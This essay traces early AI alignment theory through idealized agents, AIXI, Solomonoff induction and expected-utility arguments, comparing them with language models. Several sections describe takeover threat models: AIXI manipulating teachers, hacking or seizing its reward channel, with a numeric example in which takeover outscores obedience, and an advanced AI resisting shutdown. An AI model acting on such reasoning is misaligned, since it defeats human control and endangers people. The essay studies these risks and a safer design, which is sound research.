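# Idealized agent models and the unseen assumptions of early AI alignment research

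## Idealized agents and the assumptions they can carry

From about 2000 to 2017, most theoretical research on AI alignment described future AI using idealized agents. An idealized agent is a mathematical description of a perfect decision-maker without limits such as finite computing power. Researchers did not expect anyone to build one. They wanted to reason about machines far more capable than any they could study, and a perfect decision-maker seemed a reasonable stand-in for a very good one.

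Idealized agent models left things out, and the researchers who used them usually said so. The models also carried assumptions about what parts an AI would have, how those parts would fit together, and where its abilities would come from. The language models that arrived later did not match all of these assumptions. One hypothesis is that researchers did not notice they were making them. There are two serious alternatives. Researchers may have seen the assumptions and set them aside as unimportant, or the assumptions may have been sound for the machines the researchers had in mind, which nobody has built yet.

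### Alignment and its early researchers

Alignment is now defined broadly. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "creating/modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the present emphasis tends to fall on behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ways researchers use the word. An AI may count as aligned because it reliably does the tasks people give it, because its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society, or because it does not work towards undesirable effects in the world, up to and including taking control from humans. The phrase "AI alignment" dates from around 2016, and the people who introduced it were worried about AI takeover.

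According to Jha and colleagues, a developer who aligns a chatbot with its users' wishes is adjusting behaviour that anyone can measure, whereas research on takeover is concerned with the "optimization target" of a future AI, the state of affairs it would bring about. Asking about this target presupposes that the system has one. The target might be a component that an engineer could identify, or only a pattern in what the system does. The definition allows either, but researchers often chose models that assumed one or the other.

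Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (SI) in 2000, initially to build a safe superintelligent AI. He called this goal "Friendly AI", and the institute later turned from building such a system to studying its dangers (Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). In a 2016 assessment, the funder Open Philanthropy credited the institute with writing publicly and in depth about the problem as early as 2001, when very few others gave it much attention. In 2013 SI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and made technical research its main work, under a highly theoretical agenda called agent foundations. It stayed small, with a research team of three people in 2015.

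The other centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. In November 2006 FHI helped start the group blog Overcoming Bias, from which the forum LessWrong later grew. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), AI safety became a major focus for the institute only around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk the year before, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Much of the argument in these years took place on blogs and forums instead of in journals, so posts and their comments are primary evidence of what people assumed.

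The simplest reason early alignment researchers reasoned about ideal agents is that they had nothing else to examine. *MIRI's Approach*, an essay that Nate Soares wrote for MIRI in 2015, opens with the difficulty of making smarter-than-human machines safe without having any to work with. Researchers could use mathematics instead, and it had an academic pedigree. Burden et al. describe a turn in the 2000s from futurist speculation towards decision theory and Bayesian probability, and note that the wider field of AI was also moving towards programs modelled as rational agents that maximize expected value. Neural networks did not break through until 2012. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, acknowledges that mainstream researchers around 2008 also saw little potential in deep learning, the method behind today's systems.

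Early alignment researchers took their picture of an AI largely from the people around them, and they seldom had occasion to argue about it because everyone around them shared it. They knew that people often violate expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. But according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they "traditionally assumed" that sufficiently advanced AI would conform to it.

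### The agent loop

Idealized agent models usually have two parts, an agent and an environment, which take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation (whatever the agent can sense) and a numerical reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller.

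The letters a, o and r stand for action, observation and reward. Before step k, the agent and environment have produced the history a₁o₁r₁ … aₖ₋₁oₖ₋₁rₖ₋₁. An agent is any rule that turns such a history into the next action aₖ, and an environment is any rule that turns the same history and aₖ into oₖ and rₖ.

An agent in this sense need not be good at anything. Even a rule that always presses the same button is an agent. Theorists idealize the agent by giving it a perfect way of choosing, in which it considers every course of action, predicts the results of each, and takes the one with the highest expected total reward. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable agent, does this while weighing all computable hypotheses about its environment by their simplicity. An expected-utility maximizer chooses in a similar way, but scores outcomes with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more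 preferred outcomes.

A language model is a neural network, which is a web of connected simple computing units. Its developers first use an automatic process to adjust the strengths of the connections, over an immense number of examples, until the network predicts text well. They then usually train it further on examples of good answers and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages in order.

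A finished chatbot still fits much of the loop, with the user's message as an observation and the reply as an action. Using the loop alone therefore commits a theorist to little about how an AI works inside. Most of the commitments come from what theorists add to it.

### Declared simplifications and architectural premises

Students using a physics textbook calculate how fast an object speeds up on a frictionless slope. They know from the word "frictionless" that the problem leaves out the friction real slopes have. For a wooden block, they can correct the answer by subtracting a friction term, which is smaller for smoother slopes.

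The word "frictionless" also determines the kind of motion. Without friction, nothing can start the object turning, so it slides down the slope with acceleration g sin θ, where θ is the angle of the slope and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A solid ball on a real slope with enough grip rolls instead, and its acceleration is only five-sevenths of that, because part of the energy goes into spin. Polishing the slope a little doesn't bring the two accelerations closer as long as the ball keeps rolling. The student can't fix the frictionless answer with a small correction for friction, because it assumes the wrong kind of motion.

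A declared simplification is something that a model's users acknowledge it leaves out. In early alignment research, the standard example is limits on computing power. An architectural premise is a model's assumption, stated or not, about what parts an AI has and how they are arranged. If the ideal agent has the right parts in the right arrangement but too much computing power, an approximation that uses less may resemble a real system. But if a real system has different parts or connects them differently, such an approximation will still have the wrong architecture.

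Both kinds appear in MIRI's 2015 essay. Soares asks the reader to imagine a Jupiter-sized computer with one very simple goal, to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. He openly presents the giant computer and the simple goal as simplifications, not forecasts. He then says the program has to build a model of the world, predict what would happen under various plans, rank the predicted outcomes, and carry out a plan that ranks highly. This is a claim about the program's parts, and it does not depend on the computer's size.

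Soares acknowledged in a note that a real system would have no clean separations between these steps, but he maintained that a system which did nothing like modelling, predicting and ranking would have a hard time steering the future. He also claimed that the problems his method turned up would help researchers design safer AI "regardless of their architecture". The note is good evidence that he had noticed and considered this one assumption, but much weaker evidence that he had noticed all of them.

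Five architectural premises recur in the models of this period, though not every model carries all five:

1. The goal is a separate part, which someone could in principle read or replace while leaving the rest of the system alone.
2. Ability comes from searching over consequences: the AI does well because it predicts where its possible actions would lead and picks the best.
3. Agent and world have a clean boundary, which only observations, rewards and actions cross.
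4. The system starts without human knowledge, and has to work out from its own experience whatever it comes to know about people and their world.
5. Engineers specify the design rather than obtain it by training.

Several of these assumptions are easy to confuse with weaker claims. A commenter on the forum post *another argument against maximizer centric alignment* drew the distinction for the first assumption. The weaker claim is that a powerful agent behaves approximately as an expected-utility maximizer would. The stronger claim is that an AI will contain an explicit utility function from the moment someone switches it on, and will maximize that function from then on. Only the stronger claim makes the goal a separate part of the system. Finding no utility function inside a system would refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one.

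The fifth premise can also be read as either a forecast or a recommendation. Collier writes that the systems in Yudkowsky's posts of around 2008 were hand-coded, each with a bespoke design, which reads as a forecast. Soares was more guarded in 2015. He expected any highly reliable AI to need at least some components "built from the ground up for safety and transparency", but he thought it quite plausible that the first superintelligent systems would not be human-designed software, and he described the neural networks of his day as powerful tools whose users lacked a theory of why they worked. The success of trained systems is evidence against the forecast but has little bearing on the recommendation, because someone who thinks engineers ought to specify the design can watch the whole industry do otherwise and conclude that it is being reckless.

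### Four states of a premise

Whether a premise was invisible depends on what a particular group wrote at a particular time. There are four possibilities for each combination of premise, group and date.

The premise may be unstated, meaning that the people using the model did not write it down. Every invisible premise is unstated, but people also leave out premises they think too obvious to mention. It is also hard to show that a premise was unstated, because the record runs to millions of words of posts and comments, and failing to find a sentence in it proves little. Hindsight adds to the difficulty, because anyone who has used a language model can now name the idea that an AI starts without human knowledge, and it takes some effort to judge how easily a reader in 2008 could have done so.

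An assumption may be stated as a simplification. Researchers who used it named it and said that real systems would differ, as Soares did with the clean separation of modelling, predicting and ranking. They left those differences to be addressed later, and one can check whether anyone did so.

Researchers may state an assumption and judge it harmless, meaning they think their conclusions would hold without it. The claim that idealized agent models are useful whatever an AI's architecture is a judgement of this kind about design in general. Researchers who judge an assumption harmless have no reason to look for a correction, so if they are wrong, the error can last longer than one that began as an admitted simplification.

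An assumption may also be stated and disputed. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011 and came to criticize the agent-centred perspective of much AI safety research. According to Sandberg's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that many situations offer little need for an agent-like system with goals, and that engineers and companies are more likely to build other architectures. His criticism from within one of the two main institutes counts against the idea that nobody in the field could see the premise, but less strongly because the report appeared in 2019, after the period had ended.

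A premise can move from one state to another, and it can be in different states for different people in the same year, which is part of why the present dispute is hard to settle by quotation. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, the other title of the post about maximizers, describes how its author read *Superintelligence* and noticed how much concern about AI risk grew out of "an extremely specific model" of advanced AI, one that language models had done little to support. This supports the view that the argument relied on the premise, but it does not show that Bostrom or his readers had failed to notice it.

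Collier focuses instead on a conclusion that stayed the same after a premise changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that people would craft AIs by hand, and he concluded that a superintelligent one would end up with alien values. By 2025 he and Soares were stressing that AIs are not built this way. *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents modern AIs as "grown" and unlike handcrafted software. Collier takes the unchanged conclusion as a sign that the argument admits evidence selectively. She expects Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the essential dynamics of superintelligence never depended on an architecture. If so, the old premise was harmless, as the people who used it judged. Her review drew a rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*. The unchanged conclusion is consistent with both Collier's explanation and the answer she expects,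 so choosing between them requires checking whether the original arguments still hold without the premise.

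## AIXI, the agent defined by one equation

Marcus Hutter developed AIXI in a series of papers that culminated in a 2005 book. He wanted a complete definition of an intelligent agent, and he wrote it as a single equation. This makes AIXI a good place to look for architectural premises, because all of the model's assumptions must be in that equation or the set-up around it. Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, compares the agent to the perfect rolling sphere of physics, an unrealistic case that students must be able to picture before they attempt harder ones.

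### The equation

AIXI acts in the agent loop, so a, o and r still stand for action, observation and reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of its choice at step k like this:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) { (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) }

The brackets after argmax, max and Σ show what each operation ranges over. The last sum includes only programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

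The equation is easiest to follow from the right. Each q is a computer program that describes a possible environment. U is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Given q and a list of actions, U prints the observations and rewards that would follow in that environment. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so a program's weight, 2^(−ℓ(q)), halves with every extra bit. This weighting makes AIXI favor short programs, which are simple explanations. AIXI still keeps every program that fits its experience, however long, and it learns only by removing from the sum any program that gets an observation or reward wrong.

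The term rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from the present step to step m, the end of the agent's lifetime. The remaining symbols describe planning. Σ averages over everything the environment might send back, because the agent cannot choose that, and max picks the best action. The two alternate in the order that actions and observations occur, so a later action can depend on an earlier observation. Chess programs search in much the same way, except that they assume the opponent will make the best reply instead of averaging over possible replies.

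To turn this template into a specific agent, a theorist has to choose the set of possible actions, the set of possible observations and rewards, the universal computer U, and the lifetime m. The equation then determines every action.

No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, therefore defined AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l that run for at most time t per step. Its computing time per step grows as t × 2ˡ, which is finite but impractically long for any interesting l. In 2012 he still described AIXI itself as limit-computable, meaning that a machine given more and more time would eventually settle on AIXI's choices. Leike and Hutter (2018), in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although limit-computable agents can come within any chosen margin of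 its expected reward.

### A choice between two actions

Suppose that only two programs still fit an agent's experience, one of 10 bits and one of 12 bits. (AIXI would always have infinitely many.) Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of four to one, so dividing each by the total gives 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can take action A, which gives a reward of 1 if the 10-bit program is right, or action B, which gives a reward of 5 if the 12-bit program is right. Either action gives no reward otherwise.

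With one step left to live, the agent compares

- A: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- B: 0.2 × 5 = 1.0

and takes B, even though it thinks B will probably pay nothing. Simplicity determines how much the agent believes each program, but the choice also depends on how much is at stake.

With two steps left, the alternation of max and Σ begins to matter, because the agent sees the first reward before choosing again. Suppose it starts with B. If B yields 5, the 12-bit program is right and the agent repeats B, for a total of 10. If B yields nothing, the 12-bit program is ruled out and the agent switches to A, which now certainly yields 1. The expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 2.0 for B twice, the best plan if both actions had to be fixed in advance. Starting with A and then reacting in the same way has an expected total of 2.6. AIXI makes this comparison over every program and every sequence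 of events up to step m.

### Where the premises are in the notation

All five architectural premises have a place in the equation or its set-up, though some are more firmly fixed than others.

AIXI's equation writes the goal as a separate term, the bracketed sum of rewards rₖ + … + rₘ. A theorist can replace that sum with something else and leave the rest of the equation unchanged. The alternating chain of max and Σ is the search over consequences, which Hutter describes as a tree search that runs until the agent's death.

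The boundary between agent and world comes from how U takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. In his 2003 paper, Hutter draws the agent and the environment as two machines joined by a pair of tapes. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The environment can therefore give AIXI unfavorable observations and low rewards, but it cannot alter AIXI's computation. Critics later illustrated the problem with this separation using an agent that drops an anvil on its own head.

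The fourth premise, that the system starts without human knowledge, is in the weights. Before its first observation, AIXI has only a preference for short programs. Hutter acknowledged this in 2012, when he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and wrote that it would be "born" knowing essentially nothing about the world, so without a teacher it would run out of battery. The fifth premise is in the equation as a whole. The equation is the agent's entire design, and it has no term for a training process that might have produced a different agent.

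The notation also has no symbol that would let a theorist vary most of these assumptions. Computing power, the period's main declared simplification, is an exception. AIXItl represents it with two symbols, t and l, so a theorist can study how much it matters by asking what happens as they grow or shrink. A theorist can also shorten the lifetime m. But no parameter makes the boundary slightly leaky, mixes the goal partly into the beliefs, or replaces a tenth of the search with habit. To study an agent that relaxes these architectural premises, someone has to write a different equation.

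The starting-knowledge premise is a partial exception. Which programs count as short depends on U, so the choice of U can give AIXI prior knowledge or impair it. Jan Leike later showed that with a perversely chosen U, AIXI can take the same action forever because it judges every experiment too risky. Hutter also pointed out in 2003 that people could give AIXI whatever they know in its first observation. If that knowledge makes the environment much simpler to describe, AIXI needs correspondingly less experience to predict it well. An AIXI that receives a library this way starts without knowledge only in a technical sense, and Hutter concluded that the line between implementing the agent and training it is "unsharp".

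People may have seen an assumption even if the equation has no symbol for it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed reinforcement learning as a basis for safe AI, answered criticism from Yudkowsky in *Reply to AIRisk*. He wrote that reinforcement learning is simply a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and that Yudkowsky made the same separation when discussing goals. Hibbard was stating the first premise, and he offered it as common ground. Hutter considered a serious objection to starting from nothing. He wrote that evolution might have stored the results of an enormous computation in human genes, and that a short, cleverly designed algorithm might take far too long to catch up. He also said that a robot in the real world would need some built-in abilities to survive. By the standard of the four states, Hutter had stated the fourth premise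 and knew how it might fail.

### The reward channel

The equation has no term for the task people are rewarding. AIXI adds up the rewards it receives, and a reward counts the same whether a satisfied teacher gives it or AIXI takes over the keyboard and enters the number itself.

Hutter himself wrote in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers, and that where there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack into its reward directly. He regarded the manipulation of teachers as a problem with any intelligence superior to ours, not just AIXI. He expected AIXI to resist hacking its reward, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive.

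The comparison with drugs has a weakness. Drugs harm the person who takes them, but an agent could secure its hardware and power supply before it touched its reward. Suppose an obedient agent earns an average of 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1. Seizing control of the reward would take 50 steps, during which the agent would earn nothing. The attempt would succeed with probability 0.99, and the agent would then earn 1 on every remaining step. If it failed, the agent would earn nothing. With 1,000 steps left, the expected total reward is 900 for obeying and 0.99 × 950, or about 940, for seizing control. With 100 steps left, the totals are 90 and about 50. The numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how long the agent plans ahead and how safely it can take over.

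In his 2012 *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky used the problem to illustrate what he thought a safety specialist should be able to do, which was to read Hutter's equations, not just the English around them, and see that the agent will try to gain control of its reward channel. He later called AIXI a watershed in the history of alignment theory, partly because it was the first fully specified agent in which people could point to a misaligned goal, whereas the designer of a vaguer agent could always reply that he had meant something else.

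Yudkowsky also wrote that Hutter had realized, after talking with people from the Singularity Institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. Hutter denied ever saying this and called these mainly open questions. Yudkowsky replied that either of them might be misremembering and agreed that the denial should be public. Hutter's 2012 paper fits his denial better than Yudkowsky's account. It lists drug-taking (hacking the reward system) as something AIXI would likely not do, and leaves open whether pure reward maximizers would be friendly or killers.

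Nine years later, Hutter made the argument himself, with Cohen and Vellambi, in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate the others as AIXI gains experience. If some course of action would then let AIXI take over the world and keep its reward at the maximum, AIXI would find it and carry it out.

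The argument holds only if such a course of action exists and experience singles out the right hypothesis. Under those conditions it is hard to dispute, because it relies only on the equation. For the same reason, it is limited to an agent that receives reward as an input and chooses each action by searching for more of it. People who read AIXI closely worked out what an agent with a separate goal and a powerful search would do. They did not need to ask whether future AI would be built that way, and they could not have learned this from the equation.

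Cohen and colleagues then designed a variant without the dangerous incentive. In their design, the computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, and the agent maximizes reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. By the time the agent could affect anything outside, it has already received all the reward it is maximizing. They proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor and, under an added assumption, that it learns that meddling with the outside world gains it nothing. Like AIXI, it needs far more computation than any real computer could provide. The fix changes the period over which the agent adds up reward, which the notation does let a theorist vary.

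### The predictor inside AIXI

One half of AIXI is an agent, and the other is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The theory has the same programs, weights and universal computer as AIXI, but no actions, rewards, maximization or lifetime. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* introduces it as an ideal answer to questions such as what probably comes next in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8.

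For a sequence of symbols x, Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, define

M(x) = Σ(p) 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the shortest possible programs p whose output begins with x. (A program counts only up to the point at which it has printed x, so padding it out adds nothing.) The probability that a certain symbol comes next is M of the longer sequence divided by M(x). If the only programs left were the 10-bit and 12-bit ones from the earlier example, and the shorter one continued with a 1 and the longer one with a 0, the predictor would give 1 a probability of 0.8. It would then wait to see what came.

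Solomonoff also proved a limit on the total prediction error. Suppose a computable random process μ generates a sequence of bits, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The expected squared error, summed over an infinite sequence of predictions, is at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is below 347. Because the total is finite, the predictions eventually become nearly as good as those of someone who knew μ from the start.

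Without the agent half, two of the five premises disappear. The formula has no goal that anyone could read or replace, and it does not search over the consequences of actions. The boundary remains in a weaker form, since data come in but no action goes out. The predictor is still a specified design and still begins without knowledge, but if someone gives it human writing, it has to learn human knowledge.

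Solomonoff induction, the predictive part of AIXI, is closer than the full agent to pretraining, the first and longest stage of making a language model. *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, a forum post, observes that both predict how a sequence continues from what has come so far, under a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. However, AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts only what the environment will send back, while a language model predicts whatever is in the text, including what people decide to do. A model trained only to predict text produces a reply by drawing from those same predictions, without maximizing future reward. Later training with feedback and rewards complicates the comparison, but it starts from a predictor.

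AIXI's connection to prediction was always public. Hutter and colleagues presented AIXI in 2007 as a generalization of Solomonoff induction to agents whose actions affect their surroundings. The connection to language dates back to 1964, when Solomonoff showed how his system could learn a grammar from correct examples alone. In 2006 Hutter launched a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, on the grounds that good compression requires good prediction and that both are closely related to acting intelligently. He wrote in his 2012 survey that the best possible compressor ought to "understand" all human knowledge, an idea close to the reason text prediction turned out to be so powerful.

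But Hutter treated prediction as a step toward an agent. He described his theory as leading from induction to prediction to decision to action, and alignment researchers focused on the agent at the end. One of them, writing after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, knew of no explicit discussion before the GPT models of what would happen if text prediction kept improving, apart from a consensus among Wikipedia editors that understanding language would take general intelligence. A LessWrong question, *Is there a time series forecasting equivalent of AIXI*, asks for a formalism that does for a next-token predictor what AIXI does for a reward maximizer, and whether it has a name. One person's question is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reader could know AIXI as an agent without knowing that its prediction half was already such a formalism.

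Once language models existed, researchers compared them explicitly with Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the output of random programs to see whether the networks would learn to approximate Solomonoff induction. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other prediction tasks. The paper suggests that language models' ability to pick up new patterns from the text in front of them could also be a sign that they roughly approximate it.

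In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) derive that, for a well-trained model and a long text of t tokens (pieces of words), Solomonoff's probability for the next token is about t²/(4(t+1)²) times the model's. The factor is the same for every possible next token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The proof replaces Solomonoff's sum over all programs with a sum over codes for the text, and the length of each code depends on the model's predictions. Each token adds two bits of overhead, which produces the 4 in the factor. But the same calculation would also recover a poor predictor's probabilities, so it gives little support to the substantive claim that the sum over codes is close to the sum over all programs.

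*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite side in its title. A compressor in the sense of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, exploits the statistics of its data, whereas Solomonoff induction looks for programs that could have generated them. For example, the digits of π look statistically random, but a short program can print them. In the discussion of in-context learning, one researcher who co-wrote a paper in this line said he found the idea appealing in theory but had seen no convincing empirical evidence. Peter Bloem has since reported that pretraining on the output of random computations also helps a network predict ordinary text, which is at least encouraging. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, questions whether the theory is a suitable ideal for machine learning. He argues that it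 is meant to meet two reasonable requirements for a universal predictor, both about computability, but fails to.

The resemblance does not have to be exact to matter for the history of alignment research. By the early 2000s, the field's most precise model of superintelligence already contained a complete theory of powerful prediction without goals. Researchers could have asked what a powerful predictor without goals would be like by removing part of that model, without inventing a new formalism.

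### AIXI's present-day defenders

AIXI still has advocates, and they have answers to most of these objections. One of them, Cole Wyeth, replied to a long list of criticisms in January 2025. He first presented his replies as rebuttals of nearly all of them, then called that a drastic overstatement. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly right but too informal to show exactly what goes wrong. His sequence *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes that researchers state the supposed limitations mathematically within the theory. He expects that many can be repaired there or won't matter in practice.

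Wyeth says that AIXI maximizes reward because Hutter built it when reinforcement learning looked like a likely route to superintelligence, and that a wide class of utility functions could replace the reward sum. Laurent Orseau has already published an agent that seeks knowledge instead. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AIXI must want to press its own reward button, but it does not address doubts about the first premise, because a goal can be swapped only if it is a separate part of the agent. Wyeth acknowledges that choosing a utility function that matches human values is about as hard as alignment itself, and says AIXI's contribution is to "modularize" the problem.

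Another defence is that AIXI can be useful even if it is unreachable, as limits are in mathematics. Wyeth thinks it is valuable as the limit real agents would approach if their computing power were unbounded. Some programs do approach it. Hutter describes one, MC-AIXI-CTW, that learned Pacman, a simple form of poker and other games by trial and error without being told the rules. It used smaller versions of AIXI's parts, combining a predictor taken from data compression with a sampled version of the tree search. AIXI is clearly informative about systems like that, but its relevance to language models depends on whether they are approaching the same limit.

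Wyeth and his colleagues announced AIXI Labs, a safety organization, in July 2026. Its three-person core team includes Hutter as research director. Its work is based on the founders' belief that reinforcement learners that plan over long periods will converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though they say the claim needs more rigour and are unsure how close the convergence will be. One team member went further in the comments, calling language models the best known approximation of AIXI and saying the group was merely developing the theory.

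Researchers have also begun to use the theory to define agents with different parts. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) defines Self-AIXI, which predicts its own stream of actions and relies on learning where AIXI relies on exhaustive planning. Wyeth suspects that a related design, which treats actions and observations as one sequence to predict and then looks only one step ahead, may be a closer model of language-model agents than AIXI is. So researchers can vary the second premise, though they have to write a different equation to do it.

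Outside the AIXI group, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda draws on related ideas and aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy focuses on agents because the dangers she wants to prevent come from systems that model the world and plan in pursuit of the wrong goals, and because she expects the solution to be a system that plans in pursuit of the right ones. She does not claim that every AI is an agent, so evidence that today's chatbots work differently does not count against her choice to study agents.

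A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement found it plausible that theorists can define a series of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that AI systems trained by popular methods will do so. Reward is the quantity to maximize in AIXI's equation, whereas developers use it as a signal to produce the behaviour they want. They have settled on pretraining followed by rewards over limited episodes because people can judge those episodes and roughly predict what the system will learn from them. On this account, developers will move to longer episodes only if reward still produces the behaviour they want, which would continue to select against agents that ignore the purpose of their reward.

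## The expected-utility maximizer, from theorem to picture of a machine

AIXI is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is total reward. The general model leaves the goal open, and its users argued that any sufficiently capable AI would come to behave like an expected-utility maximizer, however people built it. The argument starts from a theorem about choices and, in some versions, ends with a claim about a machine's parts.

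### The formula and the axioms

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes the expected utility of an action a as

EU(a) = Σ(s) Cr(s) × U(sₐ)

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world. Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief that s is the actual state, and U(sₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state. The agent picks the action with the highest total.

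This is the same kind of weighted average that AIXI takes over programs, with degrees of belief in place of the programs' weights.

It is natural to read the formula as a procedure, in which the agent looks up its utilities and then calculates. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published their theorem in 1944, worked in the other direction. They started with an agent's preferences between gambles and proved that one can represent the agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms:

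- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. It either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when the chance of C is high enough.
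- Independence: if it prefers A to B, then it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is. The same holds for any other odds.

The theorem derives an agent's utilities from its choices. We assign the best outcome, A, a utility of 1 and the worst, C, a utility of 0. We then offer the agent either B for certain or a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and adjust p until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, then B has a utility of 0.7. An agent that satisfies the axioms will choose among all gambles over A, B and C as if it were multiplying these utilities by their probabilities and comparing the totals, even if it does no arithmetic. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility leaves every choice the same.

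### Money pumps

People often break these axioms, and the theorem gives them no reason to stop. The usual argument for obeying them is the money pump, a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together lose money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement. She starts with A. She pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. She now has what she started with, is $3 poorer, and would still pay to make the same trades again.

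Violations of independence are harder to spot. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) adapts the Allais paradox as an example. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Let u be the utility of $1 million and v the utility of $5 million, and set the utility of getting nothing to 0. The first preference requires u > 0.9v. The second requires 0.45v > 0.5u, or equivalently 0.9v > u, which contradicts the first.

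Yudkowsky shows how these preferences can cost the player two cents. A switch determines whether she gets $1 million or the gamble on $5 million, but first a coin flip cancels the game half the time. Before the flip, she is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the flip doesn't cancel the game, she is choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to set the switch back.

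### From avoidable losses to advanced AI

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, applied this reasoning to machines. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), he claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. He gave a ten-minute version at a conference in March 2008, which survives as the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Yudkowsky developed the argument further, and Bales later set out its premises:

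1. Someone could lead any agent that violates an axiom into a guaranteed loss, through a series of trades that the agent accepts.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy all four axioms, so by the theorem it will behave as if it maximizes expected utility.

Writers usually wanted to go beyond this and predict what the AI would do, for example that it would gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off. Some also concluded that it would have a utility function somewhere inside it.

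Omohundro and Yudkowsky gave different arguments for the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Omohundro argued that markets and natural selection only put pressure on the irrationalities that competitors are exploiting at the time, but an AI that examines and improves its own structure can also remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Yudkowsky's argument, in the 2015 Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, applies to any strong process of improvement, whoever carries it out. An AI with circular preferences about cities might spend $150 on taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back to Berkeley. Its programmers would want to stop that, and a training process that reinforces good results would discourage it.

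Yudkowsky acknowledged that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, so he limited his conclusion to how an advanced AI would look to people. He argued that if a damaging incoherence is simple enough for people to predict, the AI could find it too, and remove it. People should therefore not expect to predict any such incoherence.

### How the utility function got inside the machine

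Omohundro said in his talk that any agent must "behave as if" it maximizes expected utility or be vulnerable. A few paragraphs later, he said that the utility function is "critical to have explicitly represented" and that the system must safeguard it. The theorem supports only the first claim, which is about the agent's behaviour rather than its parts.

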